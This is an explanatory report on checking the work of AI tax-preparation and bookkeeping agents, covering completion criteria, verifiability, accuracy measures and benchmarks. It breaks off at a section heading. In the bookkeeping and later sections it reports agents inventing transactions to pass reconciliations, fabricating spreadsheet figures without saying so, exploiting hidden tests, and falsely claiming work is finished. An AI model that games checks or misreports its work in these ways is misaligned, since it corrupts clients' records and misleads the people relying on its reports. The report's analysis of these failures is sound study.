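# Checking the finished work of AI agents in tax filing and other structured professional tasks

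## What an agent hands over when it prepares a tax return

Tax-preparation agents are AI systems that read a taxpayer's documents, fill in a tax return and hand it over as finished work. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files and tax software, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions. Several companies introduced such agents to US accounting firms in 2026. Preparing a tax return is a structured task, meaning that the result has a fixed form and stated rules govern most of its entries. Bookkeeping and much other form-based office work are structured in the same way. Whether anyone can rely on an agent's work depends on what "finished" means, how often finished returns are wrong, what the available checks can find, and who is responsible for the errors they miss.

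### From documents to Form 1040

Form 1040 is the main form of the US individual income tax return. Its numbered lines run from income through deductions to the tax and then the refund or balance due. Additional forms, many of them called schedules, give the detail behind some of those lines. Schedule A lists itemised deductions, Schedule C reports a self-employed person's business profit, and Schedule E covers rental property. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models by staff of the tax-software company Column Tax, divides filing into three stages: collecting the documents, entering their contents into tax software, and calculating the return.

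Collection starts with forms that others send. Each employer gives its employees a W-2, which lists the year's wages in numbered boxes. Box 1 shows taxable wages, box 2 shows federal income tax withheld, and boxes 3 to 6 show the amounts for Social Security and Medicare. Banks, brokers and a freelancer's customers report other income on forms in the 1099 series, and partnerships report each partner's share on a Schedule K-1. A return may also need facts that don't appear on these forms, such as a child's date of birth or the number of days an owner rented out a house. In Adobe's *The new tax assistant* (2026), a survey of 1,010 full-time US workers, 33% expected trouble gathering all this.

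To enter the contents, someone has to recognise each document, discard duplicates, find the right field for each figure and work out the taxpayer's filing status. Filing status is the legal category (single, married filing jointly, head of household and so on) that determines the standard deduction and the tax rates.

A tax engine is conventional software that computes a return from entered facts by fixed rules. Bock and colleagues count only about a dozen that have ever existed. Building one mostly involves turning more than 75,000 pages of federal and state rules, written in English, into code. The arithmetic is mostly addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but the work is difficult because there are so many rules and connections between them. Line 1a of Form 1040, for example, is described as the total of box 1 across all W-2s, but under its instructions certain amounts are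 excluded. Filing status alone affects thousands of later calculations. The engine then produces a PDF for the taxpayer to read and a file in XML, a structured text format, for electronic filing with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

One TaxCalcBench case is simple enough to work through by hand. The taxpayer has two W-2s and files for tax year 2024 as head of household, a status that broadly covers an unmarried person who pays most of the cost of a home shared with a child or another dependant. The standard deduction is a fixed sum taxpayers may subtract from income instead of listing their actual expenses.

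| Form 1040 line | What goes there | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Box 1 wages from both W-2s ($32,456 + $15,444) | $47,900 |
| 14 | Deductions (here, only the standard deduction) | $21,900 |
| 15 | Taxable income | $26,000 |
| 16 | Tax, before credits | $2,792 |

Credits such as the Child Tax Credit would then reduce the $2,792, and the tax already withheld from wages would decide between a refund and a payment. Four errors could enter this return:

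- The tax line reads $2,789, which is $3 too low, because the agent applied percentage rates where the IRS requires a lookup table.
- The agent misreads a digit on the second W-2 and enters $15,494 for $15,444. Taxable income becomes $26,050 and the tax $2,798.
- The taxpayer had a third job for part of the year, and its W-2 never reaches the agent. The wage total agrees with the documents supplied and is still too low.
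- The facts do not support head-of-household status. A single filer's standard deduction for 2024 was $14,600, so taxable income should have been $33,300.

Checking a return for errors like these requires an answer key, the known correct result. The IRS does not supply one, and Bock and colleagues point out that it maintains no tax engine of its own, so each software company has to work out the right answers for itself. Column Tax's specialists wrote the 51 cases in TaxCalcBench by hand and verified them with the company's engine. For tax year 2025, researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab had a certified public accountant (CPA) design ten cases. A language model then generated taxpayer facts to exercise a wider range of rules, and a coded rule system computed the correct return for each case. The CPA then reviewed all 55 cases, according to DAPLab. Both sets consist of invented taxpayers.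 A real client's return has no answer key, so whoever checks it has to find a substitute.

### Where the agent stops and a person takes over

Most public information about the AI tax agents of 2026 comes from the companies that sell them. These companies say their agents do most of the data entry, use conventional tax software for the calculation, and produce a draft that a person has to approve.

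Ready to Review, a Thomson Reuters product for accounting firms, is typical. According to the company's *Complete tax returns faster with Ready to Review*, the firm uploads the client's documents and last year's return, and gets back a draft of a simple 1040 with links to the source documents. The company's *AI-native tax preparation* describes the steps in between. A "gather agent" extracts and sorts the figures and enters them into Thomson Reuters' tax engine. A second agent runs the engine and works through its diagnostics, which are warnings about missing or inconsistent entries. The firm's staff handle whatever still needs judgement, review the draft, get the client's signature and file the return. The product fully automates only simple returns, and staff enter part of the data for the others.

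OpenAI and Thrive Holdings, a company that owns and operates service businesses, built a system called Tax AI for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues (2026) say in *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* that it processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 season and saved practitioners about a third of their preparation time. Practitioners upload source files and notes about the client, and Tax AI creates a submission for the tax engine, with citations linking the extracted values to the source material. The system records what the agent proposed, what the practitioner changed and what went into the filed return, and the developers use repeated corrections to improve the product.

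TaxGPT (2026) uses stronger language, claiming that its agent completes returns "without a human touching the keyboard". According to the announcement, the agent opens the firm's own tax software in a browser and types in the data as a human preparer would. But it also flags anything requiring human judgement and passes the return to a second AI agent for review, after which a CPA signs off.

With Magnetic, another start-up, people review each return twice. According to Accounting Today's *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (2026), one AI agent plans the return and assigns each schedule to a separate agent. A CPA or an enrolled agent (a human tax practitioner with a federal licence) working for Magnetic then reviews every return and fixes what the software missed. The accounting firm receives the completed file for its tax software, a bookmarked PDF of the source documents,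 and a page of notes on missing documents and items for follow-up. Its staff then spend 20 to 30 minutes reviewing the return before sending it on.

The newest products divide the work the same way. Wolters Kluwer added agents to its TaxWise software on 5 October 2026. They produce a "review-ready" draft, and the preparer approves every return before filing. TurboTax, Intuit's consumer product, runs its agents on top of a conventional engine, and a customer who files without expert help is the only human reviewer. Intuit plans to offer some of these customers an option later in the season to have an expert review, sign and file the return they prepared with AI.

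All of these agents, including those with "gather" in their name, start from documents that somebody has already gathered. An agent may flag a document that seems to be missing, which is partly what Magnetic's notes are for, but it cannot read a W-2 that the client never provided. The agents also work with conventional tax software, which looks up the tax in the proper table, so the $3 error listed above is mainly a risk for people who ask a chatbot to work out the whole return.

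### How many taxpayers use AI on their own

Surveys disagree on how common this is. In Adobe's sample of full-time workers, 26% reported using AI for the returns they filed in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (2026) described this figure more broadly, as the share of "people" using AI. Adobe's sample also included many people with 1099 income (40%), who use AI more than W-2 employees do (31% versus 22%). Qlik's *Mid-Career Americans Emerge as AI-Power Users During the 2026 Tax Season* (2026) reports a survey of 2,001 people for the software company, in which 11% of those required to file had used AI for tax help or planned to. Age probably accounts for part of the gap, since Qlik's respondents included people outside full-time work and only 2% of those aged 55 and over used AI. Qlik's figure looks like the better guide to taxpayers in general.

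Both percentages group people who asked a chatbot what a deduction means with people who uploaded every document, so neither shows how many returns an AI system prepared. Qlik's respondents saw value in finding deductions (26%), reviewing a completed return (25%), answering general questions (25%) and filling in sections of a return (23%), and tax software remained the most common way to file. According to OpenAI data reported by GovTech (2026), ChatGPT had four times as many tax-related searches in the first quarter of 2026 as a year before, though the rise may partly reflect growth in ChatGPT's overall use. About 30% of the questions concerned filing forms and using tax software.

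Interest in AI has not led to more trust in it. The Tax Adviser's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026) reported that 37% of respondents to a survey for the invoicing company Invoice Home would consider trusting AI over a tax professional, down from 43% in 2025. Many tax professionals use AI, but mostly for work other than preparing returns. In The Tax Adviser's *2026 tax software survey* (2026), 65% of the 1,808 CPAs who prepared returns for a fee used AI for tax research, and the share with no plans to use it at all fell from 24.3% to 16% in a year.

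### Five things that "done" can mean

A firm that receives a "completed" return from an agent needs to know what has been completed. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI systems that do office work, treats the conditions for valid completion as part of the task. It also distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers its result from work that stays open until other people have assessed or approved it. A tax return is the second kind, because a reviewer may change it, the taxpayer has to sign it, and the IRS can question it later. At least five conditions could count as "done", and a return can meet one while failing the next.

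The weakest condition for treating a return as finished is that the agent outputs a message that it is. An agent can output that message without finishing the return, so the message proves nothing. The models that Bock and colleagues tested in 2025 could not produce the XML file that the IRS requires, so the test asked for plain text instead. A model of that kind could print every line of the example correctly and announce a completed return, yet leave the taxpayer with nothing to file electronically. This is a false completion, a report that work is done when it is not. The term also covers an agent that passes a formal test without doing the work the test is meant to check.

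Acceptance by the filing system is better evidence because it comes from outside the agent. But the system checks only the file's format and a limited set of consistency rules, and does not independently recalculate the whole return. A return with an incorrect $2,789 on the tax line can pass if later lines carry that figure forward consistently.

A stricter condition is that the calculation follows from the entries. A properly working tax engine meets this condition whether or not the entries are true. In the return with the missing W-2, the $26,000 of taxable income and $2,792 of tax follow from the two W-2s the agent received. With the misread wage figure, $2,798 is likewise the correct tax on the income entered, even though that income is wrong.

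The entries may also have to include every relevant fact, each recorded correctly. Processing the documents well is not enough to meet this condition, because the agent also has to find out what is missing. DAPLab's *TaxBench* (2026), a benchmark still in development, will therefore test whether agents ask for missing information as well as whether they apply the rules. Yet a return can have all its facts and still misapply the law. For example, an agent might select head of household even though the file correctly records that the taxpayer's only child spent most of the year at the other parent's home. Accounting Today relays a less obvious example from Magnetic, in which mortgage interest is entered on Schedule A in the correct amount but should have been assigned to the taxpayer's home office.

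The most demanding condition is that the legal judgements are defensible. This is a looser standard than correctness, since tax law leaves some questions open and two competent preparers can reach different answers on the same facts. For instance, whether a room qualifies as a home office depends on how the taxpayer uses it. The example return meets this condition only if the taxpayer qualifies as a head of household, which cannot be determined from the amounts on the form.

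Phrases such as "ready for review" are fairly weak claims by this scale. The tax engine does the calculation, and links to the source documents help a reviewer confirm the entries in the draft. The reviewer still has to check whether a document is missing and whether the law supports the positions taken, and a tidy draft gives little indication of either.

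## Why tasks with clear completion criteria are the easiest to automate

A completion criterion is a test, set beforehand, for whether a task counts as done. For a tax return, acceptance by the IRS filing system is a weak criterion, and agreement with an answer key is a strict one. Many AI researchers expect models to take over work with clear criteria first, because developers can train a model on results they can check. Some economists reach a similar conclusion by considering the buyer, who can safely hand work to an agent only if someone can check the result at a reasonable cost.

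### Cheap checks make training easier

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The argument from training has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning needs scores for a very large number of attempts.
2. Developers can afford that many scores only if each check is cheap.
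3. The scores help only if they rise when the work gets better.
4. Models should therefore improve fastest on tasks with cheap, accurate checks.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls this conclusion "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He starts from the observation that many tasks take far longer to do than to check. A sudoku puzzle may need dozens of trial entries, but anyone can confirm a completed grid in a minute. Wei then lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

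- **Objective truth:** people agree on which solutions are good.
- **Speed:** a check takes seconds.
- **Scale:** many checks can run at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the quality of the work.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as pass or fail them.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that a model can practise a task when developers can start a fresh attempt at will, run a great many attempts, and reward each one automatically. He contrasts this with conventional software, which automates whatever a programmer can specify as rules. His examples include bookkeeping, which computers were already changing in the 1980s.

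In tax preparation, AI adds most when reading clients' documents, because the method is hard to specify but the result is easy to check. Nobody can write a rule that finds the right figure on every broker's statement, however oddly laid out, but it is easy to tell whether an extracted figure matches a known answer. The tax calculation itself follows clear rules, which programmers long ago built into tax engines. For ledger work with similarly clear rules, *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), recommends ordinary programs over language models.

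The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it governs the pace of progress is weaker than the word "law" implies. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would not easily become popular, so there are few measurements of progress on other tasks to compare. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) similarly says that tests of hard-to-verify skills are so awkward to build that people mostly judge those skills from daily use. Some of the apparent gap in progress between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks may come from what researchers can measure.

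### How tax filing meets the five conditions

Tax filing meets Wei's conditions well on practice cases, where developers have an answer key, and much less well on a real client's return.

| Wei's condition | Practice return with an answer key | Real client's return |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, if the case avoids open legal questions | For most entries, but not for every legal judgement |
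| Speed | A program compares the lines almost instantly | A reviewer needs minutes or hours |
| Scale | Thousands of comparisons can run at once | The number of qualified reviewers sets the limit |
| Low noise | Good, if the key is right and the case realistic | Mixed, because reviewers and filing systems miss errors |
| Continuous reward | The share of correct lines gives a rough score | The same score, once a reviewer has corrected the return |

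Practice cases make it possible for developers to train models on tax work. Column Tax's specialists had to write and verify their 51 test cases only once, and any number of models can now attempt them. Real returns provide a noisier signal. OpenAI and Thrive Holdings' Tax AI records the changes practitioners make to its drafts, but an unchanged entry may be correct or may contain an error the practitioner missed.

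Continuous reward is harder to get right than it appears from the table. In the head-of-household example, misreading a digit on the W-2 changes taxable income by $50 and makes three lines wrong (wages, taxable income and tax). Choosing the wrong filing status changes taxable income by $7,300 and also makes three lines wrong (deductions, taxable income and tax). A score based on the share of correct lines is the same for both errors, so a model trained on it gets no more reward for avoiding the larger one.

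### When handing over the work makes economic sense

A buyer cares less about how a model learned a task than about whether its work is worth having. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this choice with two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and available knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

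Feedback delay is the time before the true outcome becomes known. The formula includes it because whoever approves the work remains responsible for any hidden error in the meantime. Experience reduces the cost because experts can often predict the outcome without waiting, but they also charge more.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, a task is safe to delegate if the agent costs less than a human worker and verification costs less than the buyer is willing to pay for it. They call these tasks the "Safe Industrial Zone". If the agent is cheap but checking its work costs more than the buyer will pay, the task falls into the "Runaway Risk Zone". Tasks that are expensive to automate stay with people, whether or not the results are easy to check.

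For an accounting firm that could prepare a return itself, the agent and the check together have to cost less than doing the work by hand. Suppose a preparer earning $60 an hour needs two hours for a return, which costs $120, and using an agent costs $10. With a 30-minute review at the same wage, the total is $40 and the firm saves $80. If the reviewer has to reread every document and needs the full two hours, the total is $130, which is $10 more than preparing the return by hand. Errors also reduce the saving. If the reviewed drafts contain one more $500 error in every 20 returns than the preparer's own work would have, that adds $25 a return and reduces the $80 saving to $55.

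An AI agent's price is rarely the obstacle to automating a task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared human freelancers with AI agents on 16 office tasks. The humans charged $24.79 per task on average, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model behind it. These prices include failed attempts but not the cost of checking the work, which determines whether automation is worthwhile.

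Catalini and colleagues assume their cost formulas rather than estimating them from data. They point out that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits their model, but we would see the same pattern if early AI systems were just best at those tasks.

The argument for delegation is stronger for some parts of a tax return than for others. A tax engine flags a missing entry immediately, and a reviewer can compare a wage figure with its W-2 in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether the IRS will accept a home-office deduction. An accounting firm could therefore let an agent fill in the wage entries with little risk and still have good reason to decide on the home-office deduction itself.

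### When checking costs as much as doing

However, checking an answer may take as much work as producing it. Wei's example is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as long to check as to calculate. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives an example closer to tax work, in which one figure has to be pulled from a particular table in each of a million PDFs. To check an answer, someone has to repeat the whole task by opening the PDF, finding the table and reading the figure. Much of tax data entry consists of these same steps.

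Among the freelancers that Wang and colleagues studied, those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower and spent extra time checking and correcting the AI's output. But the slowdown figure comes from only about three workflows, since about a quarter of the 48 human workflows involved AI and only a quarter of those used it for the whole task. Wang and colleagues add that people who delegate everything may also have less expertise to begin with.

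Checking a sum takes as many steps as calculating it, but this doesn't matter because a conventional program can repeat the addition in almost no time. The work of reading documents is harder to reduce, but a firm can remove part of it. If an agent links each entry to its place in the source document, the reviewer only has to compare two numbers, which takes much less time than searching for one of them.

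Wei also describes preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance, which takes effort but makes every later check easy. This works very well for training and for software that many people will use. It helps less with one client's tax return, because the facts are new each time and somebody would have to prepare the return correctly to get the key.

### Training without an official answer key

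A distinction in Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* largely answers, for training, the objection that tax filing is hard to verify because it has no official answer key. Systems that search for a solution to a single problem need a reliable score for that problem. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. In reinforcement learning on tasks with known answers, developers use privileged information, such as an answer key, to score the model on training cases, and hope that it will then do well on cases it has never seen.

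Developers of tax agents therefore need correct answers only for their practice returns, and they can produce those answers themselves, as Column Tax and DAPLab did for their tests. If the model learns the work properly, it should also handle returns that have no answer key.

Practice cases are tidier than real files, so a model may learn to read clean forms and still fail on a blurred scan or a client's handwritten note. Whoever writes the answer key may also misread the law. Training would then reward the misreading, and a test that used the same key would mark the same mistake as correct.

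This reply doesn't help the user of a finished return. An agent's good results on practice cases make an error in a particular client's return less likely, but the user can't tell from them whether that return contains one.

### Different reasons why work is hard to check

The argument so far treats verifiability as a single scale, but work can be hard to check for unrelated reasons. Yang separates tasks that are expensive to verify from those, such as judging a poem, that have no objective standard. The venture-capital firm Founder Collective adds delay and scarce data as further causes. All of these occur in tax preparation, along with one more that is especially important there:

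- **Expense:** someone has to reread every transaction on a long broker's statement to confirm a total.
- **Delay:** the IRS may question a deduction years after the taxpayer claimed it.
- **Disagreement:** the law leaves some questions open, as in the home-office example.
- **Scarce data:** an unusual form may appear in so few returns that developers have little to test against.
- **Missing evidence:** nothing in the client's file may reveal that a third W-2 exists.

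Expense is the mildest of these obstacles to automation, because there is a correct answer and a developer can pay a specialist to find it. Once the specialist has worked through the broker's statement, it can serve as a practice case for years. Paying for more checks doesn't settle an open legal question, because the specialist's answer would be only one defensible view. When evidence is missing, someone has to ask the client or look at last year's return, because checking the existing entries more carefully won't supply it.

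Most lines of a tax return have a clear criterion, though many of them take a lot of work to check. Fewer parts have no clear criterion, but a single one of them, such as filing status, can change the whole result.

### Checks that nobody carries out

Even when a task has a correct answer and checking it is affordable, the check may not get done. In the invented example above, skipping the 30-minute review would save the firm another $30 per return. If errors in unreviewed returns cost $100 on average, skipping the review costs more than it saves overall. The firm may still profit if clients bear most of that cost or if the errors come to light long after the busy season. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a general incentive to deploy unverified agents, because the company gets the saving while others share the risk.

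In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray finds the same pressure in software, where AI tools produce more code than people can read and companies often release it anyway. A consumer may likewise have every document needed to check a tax return prepared by an AI system and still file it after only glancing at the refund.

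Clear criteria still make automation easier. If anything, automation becomes cheaper in the short run, because buyers can skip the expensive step of checking the work. But work can then be automated without being checked. The best protection is a criterion that software applies every time without anyone choosing to use it, such as a tax engine's warning about a missing entry. However, an agent can satisfy an automatic criterion in the wrong way.

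### Meeting the criterion without doing the work

The most serious objection is that training rewards agents for passing a check, which they can sometimes do without doing the work. The result is a false completion. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as agents take on more work that nobody verifies.

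Bookkeeping is the clearest example. At the end of each month, an accountant "closes the books" by recording the remaining transactions, assigning each to the right account and confirming that the ledger agrees with outside records. The last step includes reconciliation, in which the accountant compares the ledger's cash balance with the bank statement and accounts for any difference.

Suppose a company's ledger shows $51,300 in cash and its bank statement shows $50,000, because nobody recorded a $1,300 loan repayment. The right correction is to record the repayment. An agent could instead enter a fictitious software bill for $1,300. The cash balances would then match and the reconciliation would pass, but the company's recorded profit would be $1,300 too low and its recorded debt $1,300 too high.

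#### AccountingBench

In 2025 the company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tested whether language models could close the books of a real software business month after month. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose used a year of financial data from a company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with a CPA's. After the first month, the strongest models were usually within 1% of the CPA. Later, their balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

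Members of the Penrose team explained their methods in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces. The models received the company's list of accounts, eight months of earlier transactions, and tools for querying the data and writing Python code. Claude and Grok 4 stayed within the range Penrose expected of a CPA for the first few months. The team ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run may have been less accurate.

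Some of the decline came from ordinary mistakes that built up. A model might start a month with a bank balance more than $100,000 off from the statement, fail to find the cause, and carry the problem into the next month. It might also record a web-hosting bill as a software subscription instead of a cost of providing the service. Lee adds in *AI In Accounting*, a summary for an accounting firm, that the models tended to record income and expenses when cash changed hands, although the company's accounts had to record them when they were earned or incurred.

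Yet the models continued to pass the reconciliation checks, and Penrose found that they sometimes did so by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make the totals agree. In one log, a model facing a mismatch wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." The team had explicitly told the models not to do this, which helped at first, but the models later ignored the instructions. Penrose also cleared the models' working memory every month and gave them access to their earlier decisions, so an overlong conversation cannot fully explain the decline. One team member thought the errors looked more like reward hacking (exploiting a score) than random invention.

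A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers often force accounts to balance too, by adding "plug" entries. An honest plug is labeled so that someone can investigate it later, whereas an invented bill looks like any other expense.

#### Made-up figures in other office work

Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in a task much closer to tax preparation. They asked agents to copy the contents of scanned bills into a spreadsheet. One agent could not read the scans, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers and did not report the problem. In another task, an agent struggled to extract figures from company reports supplied by a user, so it looked for other copies online. That did little harm because the reports were public, but an agent could not find another copy of a client's W-2 this way.

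Across all 16 tasks, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than those of the human workers, although most agents continued to the end of the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the false results by rewarding agents for producing an output without checking its quality. They did not train the models, so this is a hypothesis. The agent was able to do the scanned-bill task when they gave it a description of how a human did the job. It then read the bills one at a time and completed the spreadsheet correctly.

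These agents used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and reading scans is one of the skills most likely to have improved since. Agents that read scans better would have one less reason to invent figures, but their spreadsheets would be no better as evidence of where the figures came from.

#### Later models

AI models still do poorly on long jobs in more recent accounting tests, though these tests don't directly measure whether invented transactions are still common. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* covers 160 month-end tasks at fictional companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight of its attempts. On 58% of the tasks, every model failed every attempt. About seven in ten failures by the top three models were reasoning failures, such as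 finding a discrepancy and then leaving it out of the final journal entry.

Models do better on shorter tasks. ERP News reported in April 2026 on tests by DualEntry, an accounting-software company, in which models exceeded 90% accuracy on classifying transactions and on journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that in a later edition of the tests, the best model still got about one task in six wrong. These figures deserve some caution because DualEntry sells software in this market, but they show the same pattern as Mercor's. Clear criteria help, but task length and the number of connected steps also matter.

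The best recent evidence on gaming comes from software. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on automatically scored programming tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic agent setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

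The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
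|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate it measured is not a reliable estimate for tax agents. The results matter for other structured work because a passing score meant very different things depending on how the model had obtained it, even in a field where automatic checks are unusually good.

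Agents also falsely claim to have finished when there is no formal test to exploit. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes models that stop early, claim to have finished and play down problems, mostly on larger tasks that are hard to check with a program. The essay relies on its author's own experience and gives no rate, but it suggests that avoiding formal criteria would not solve the problem, and doing so would leave the user with only the agent's message to go on.

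#### What a stronger criterion requires

One participant in the Hacker News discussion proposed letting an AI agent try again until its work passes an automatic check. This works if the check is thorough, but can let more errors through if it isn't. Suppose that each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a 30% chance of being wrong and failing the check, and a 10% chance of being wrong and passing. After one attempt, 10% of jobs contain an undetected error and another 30% are flagged for a person to review. If the agent makes independent attempts until one passes, every job eventually passes, but one in seven (10 out of 70) contains an undetected error. An agent that corrects its mistake after a rejection would do better than this, while one that changes only what the check examines would do worse.

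A better criterion requires evidence that the agent cannot write into the file itself. In the bookkeeping example, requiring every expense to match both a bank transaction and a supplier's invoice would expose the fictitious software bill. In a tax return, an agent could clear the engine's warning about a child's missing date of birth by entering any plausible date. Requiring the date to match a document from the client makes that much harder, but the agent could still invent a date if it also produces the link to the document and nobody opens it.

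The argument for automating structured work first still holds, because clear criteria make such work easier to train for and delegate, even when an agent can game them. But the criteria protect the user only to the extent that they capture the purpose of the work. A tax return is supposed to report the right tax based on true and complete facts, and a return with no remaining warnings may still use an invented date of birth or omit a third W-2.

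## How often finished returns are wrong, and how errors are counted

In 2025, Bock and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on tax returns. At one setting, it got 81% of the lines right but only 31% of the returns. Both figures describe the same attempts, and a company could truthfully advertise either. A published accuracy rate for a tax agent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error, which entries were checked, and how many attempts the agent had.

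### Measures of accuracy

Field accuracy is the share of individual entries that match the answer key. Whole-return accuracy is the share of returns in which every checked entry matches. Whole-return accuracy is closer to what clients care about, because they file whole returns. Field accuracy gives a reviewer some idea of how many corrections to expect.

Whoever counts errors must also decide which entries to check. Bock and colleagues compared only the lines of Form 1040 that most affect the tax and the refund. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on software that fills in spreadsheet forms, counts a form as correct only if the fields that should be blank are also blank. Blanks should count when judging a whole form, but including them can inflate field accuracy. Suppose a form has 100 fields and a taxpayer needs 20 of them. An agent that gets four of the 20 wrong and leaves the other 80 blank has a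 field accuracy of 80% on the fields it had to fill and 96% on all 100.

Some tests allow small errors. Bock and colleagues report a lenient score, which accepts any line within $5 of the answer key. In the head-of-household example, the $3 error on the tax line passes. The misread digit on the W-2 still fails, because it makes the wages $50 too high and the tax $6 too high. The lenient score helps separate tiny differences from larger ones, but the IRS allows no such margin on a real return, apart from occasional ambiguity about rounding.

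An agent may also get a return right once and wrong the next time. The usual measure of reliability is pass^k, the share of cases that a model gets right in all of k attempts. If an agent is right 64% of the time and always succeeds on the same cases, its pass^5 is also 64%. If it instead has a 64% chance of success on each attempt at every case, its pass^5 is 0.64^5, or about 11%. Bock and colleagues ran every case four times at each setting and found that pass^k scores fell as k rose, so some of the correct returns were partly due to luck.

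The accounting firm Rivet publishes pass^5 scores, which count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly on all five attempts, for its own benchmark of client questions. The best score for tax knowledge is 84.2% on one attempt and 42.3% on all five. Rivet seems to have calculated the five-attempt scores by assuming that every question is equally hard, because 0.842 to the fifth power is 42.3% and its other pairs of scores follow the same formula. This assumption tends to make models look less reliable than they are, because a question that a model always gets wrong lowers its five-attempt score no more than its one-attempt score. In one of Rivet's examples, most models wrongly said that New York taxes the gain on certain small-company shares, and a client who had received the same wrong answer from three chatbots was already planning to move out of the state.

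### Why a few wrong fields spoil many returns

Small error rates add up quickly over a whole return. If each field has the same chance of being right and errors are independent, then:

whole-return accuracy = field accuracy ^ number of fields

For a return with 40 fields, this gives:

| Field accuracy | Returns fully correct |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

To get 95% of these returns fully right, an agent would need a field accuracy of about 99.87%, or one error in roughly 780 fields.

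Real errors are not independent, though, and the result depends on where they fall. Take 100 returns with 40 fields each and 40 errors among them, so that field accuracy is 99%:

| Where the 40 errors fall | Returns fully correct |
|---|---|
| All in one return | 99 |
| At random | About 67 |
| One each in 40 returns | 60 |

Errors often cluster within a return because later lines depend on earlier ones. In one of Bock and colleagues' cases, the taxpayer qualified for the Premium Tax Credit, which subsidises health insurance. Gemini 2.5 Flash used $15,060 as the federal poverty level instead of $14,580, and mixed up the lines of the form for the credit. The wrong result carried over to Schedule 2 and then to line 17 of Form 1040, and the return was wrong from that point on.

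This bunching explains why whole-return accuracy is often better than the formula predicts. At 81% field accuracy, a return with 20 checked lines would have less than a 2% chance of being fully right if errors were independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31% of returns fully right because many of its wrong lines were in the same returns and came from the same few mistakes.

Longer calculations have more steps that can go wrong. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, mapped 1,847 fields on 26 tax forms. More than half of the fields just hold facts about the taxpayer, but some results depend on a chain of up to 30 calculations. Errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were concentrated in the longer chains.

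One mistake can also recur across many returns. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.5 translated the tax forms into a program, which then calculated the returns. The program got 91.4% of the fields right but only 35.3% of the returns, mainly because its rule for line 35a, the refund, was wrong, so every return with a refund failed. A developer who saw all the returns could correct most of the failures by fixing that rule, but someone reviewing just one of the affected returns would find only a single wrong line.

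The same gap appears outside tax. In *CLAIRE* (2026), a study of software for healthcare administration forms, one method got 94.1% of fields right but completed only 51.8% of forms. It did poorly on fields that appear only after an earlier answer, also scoring 51.8% for completing them. Tax returns have many such conditional parts. For example, freelance income on Schedule C usually requires another schedule for self-employment tax.

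### TaxCalcBench and the Tax Table error

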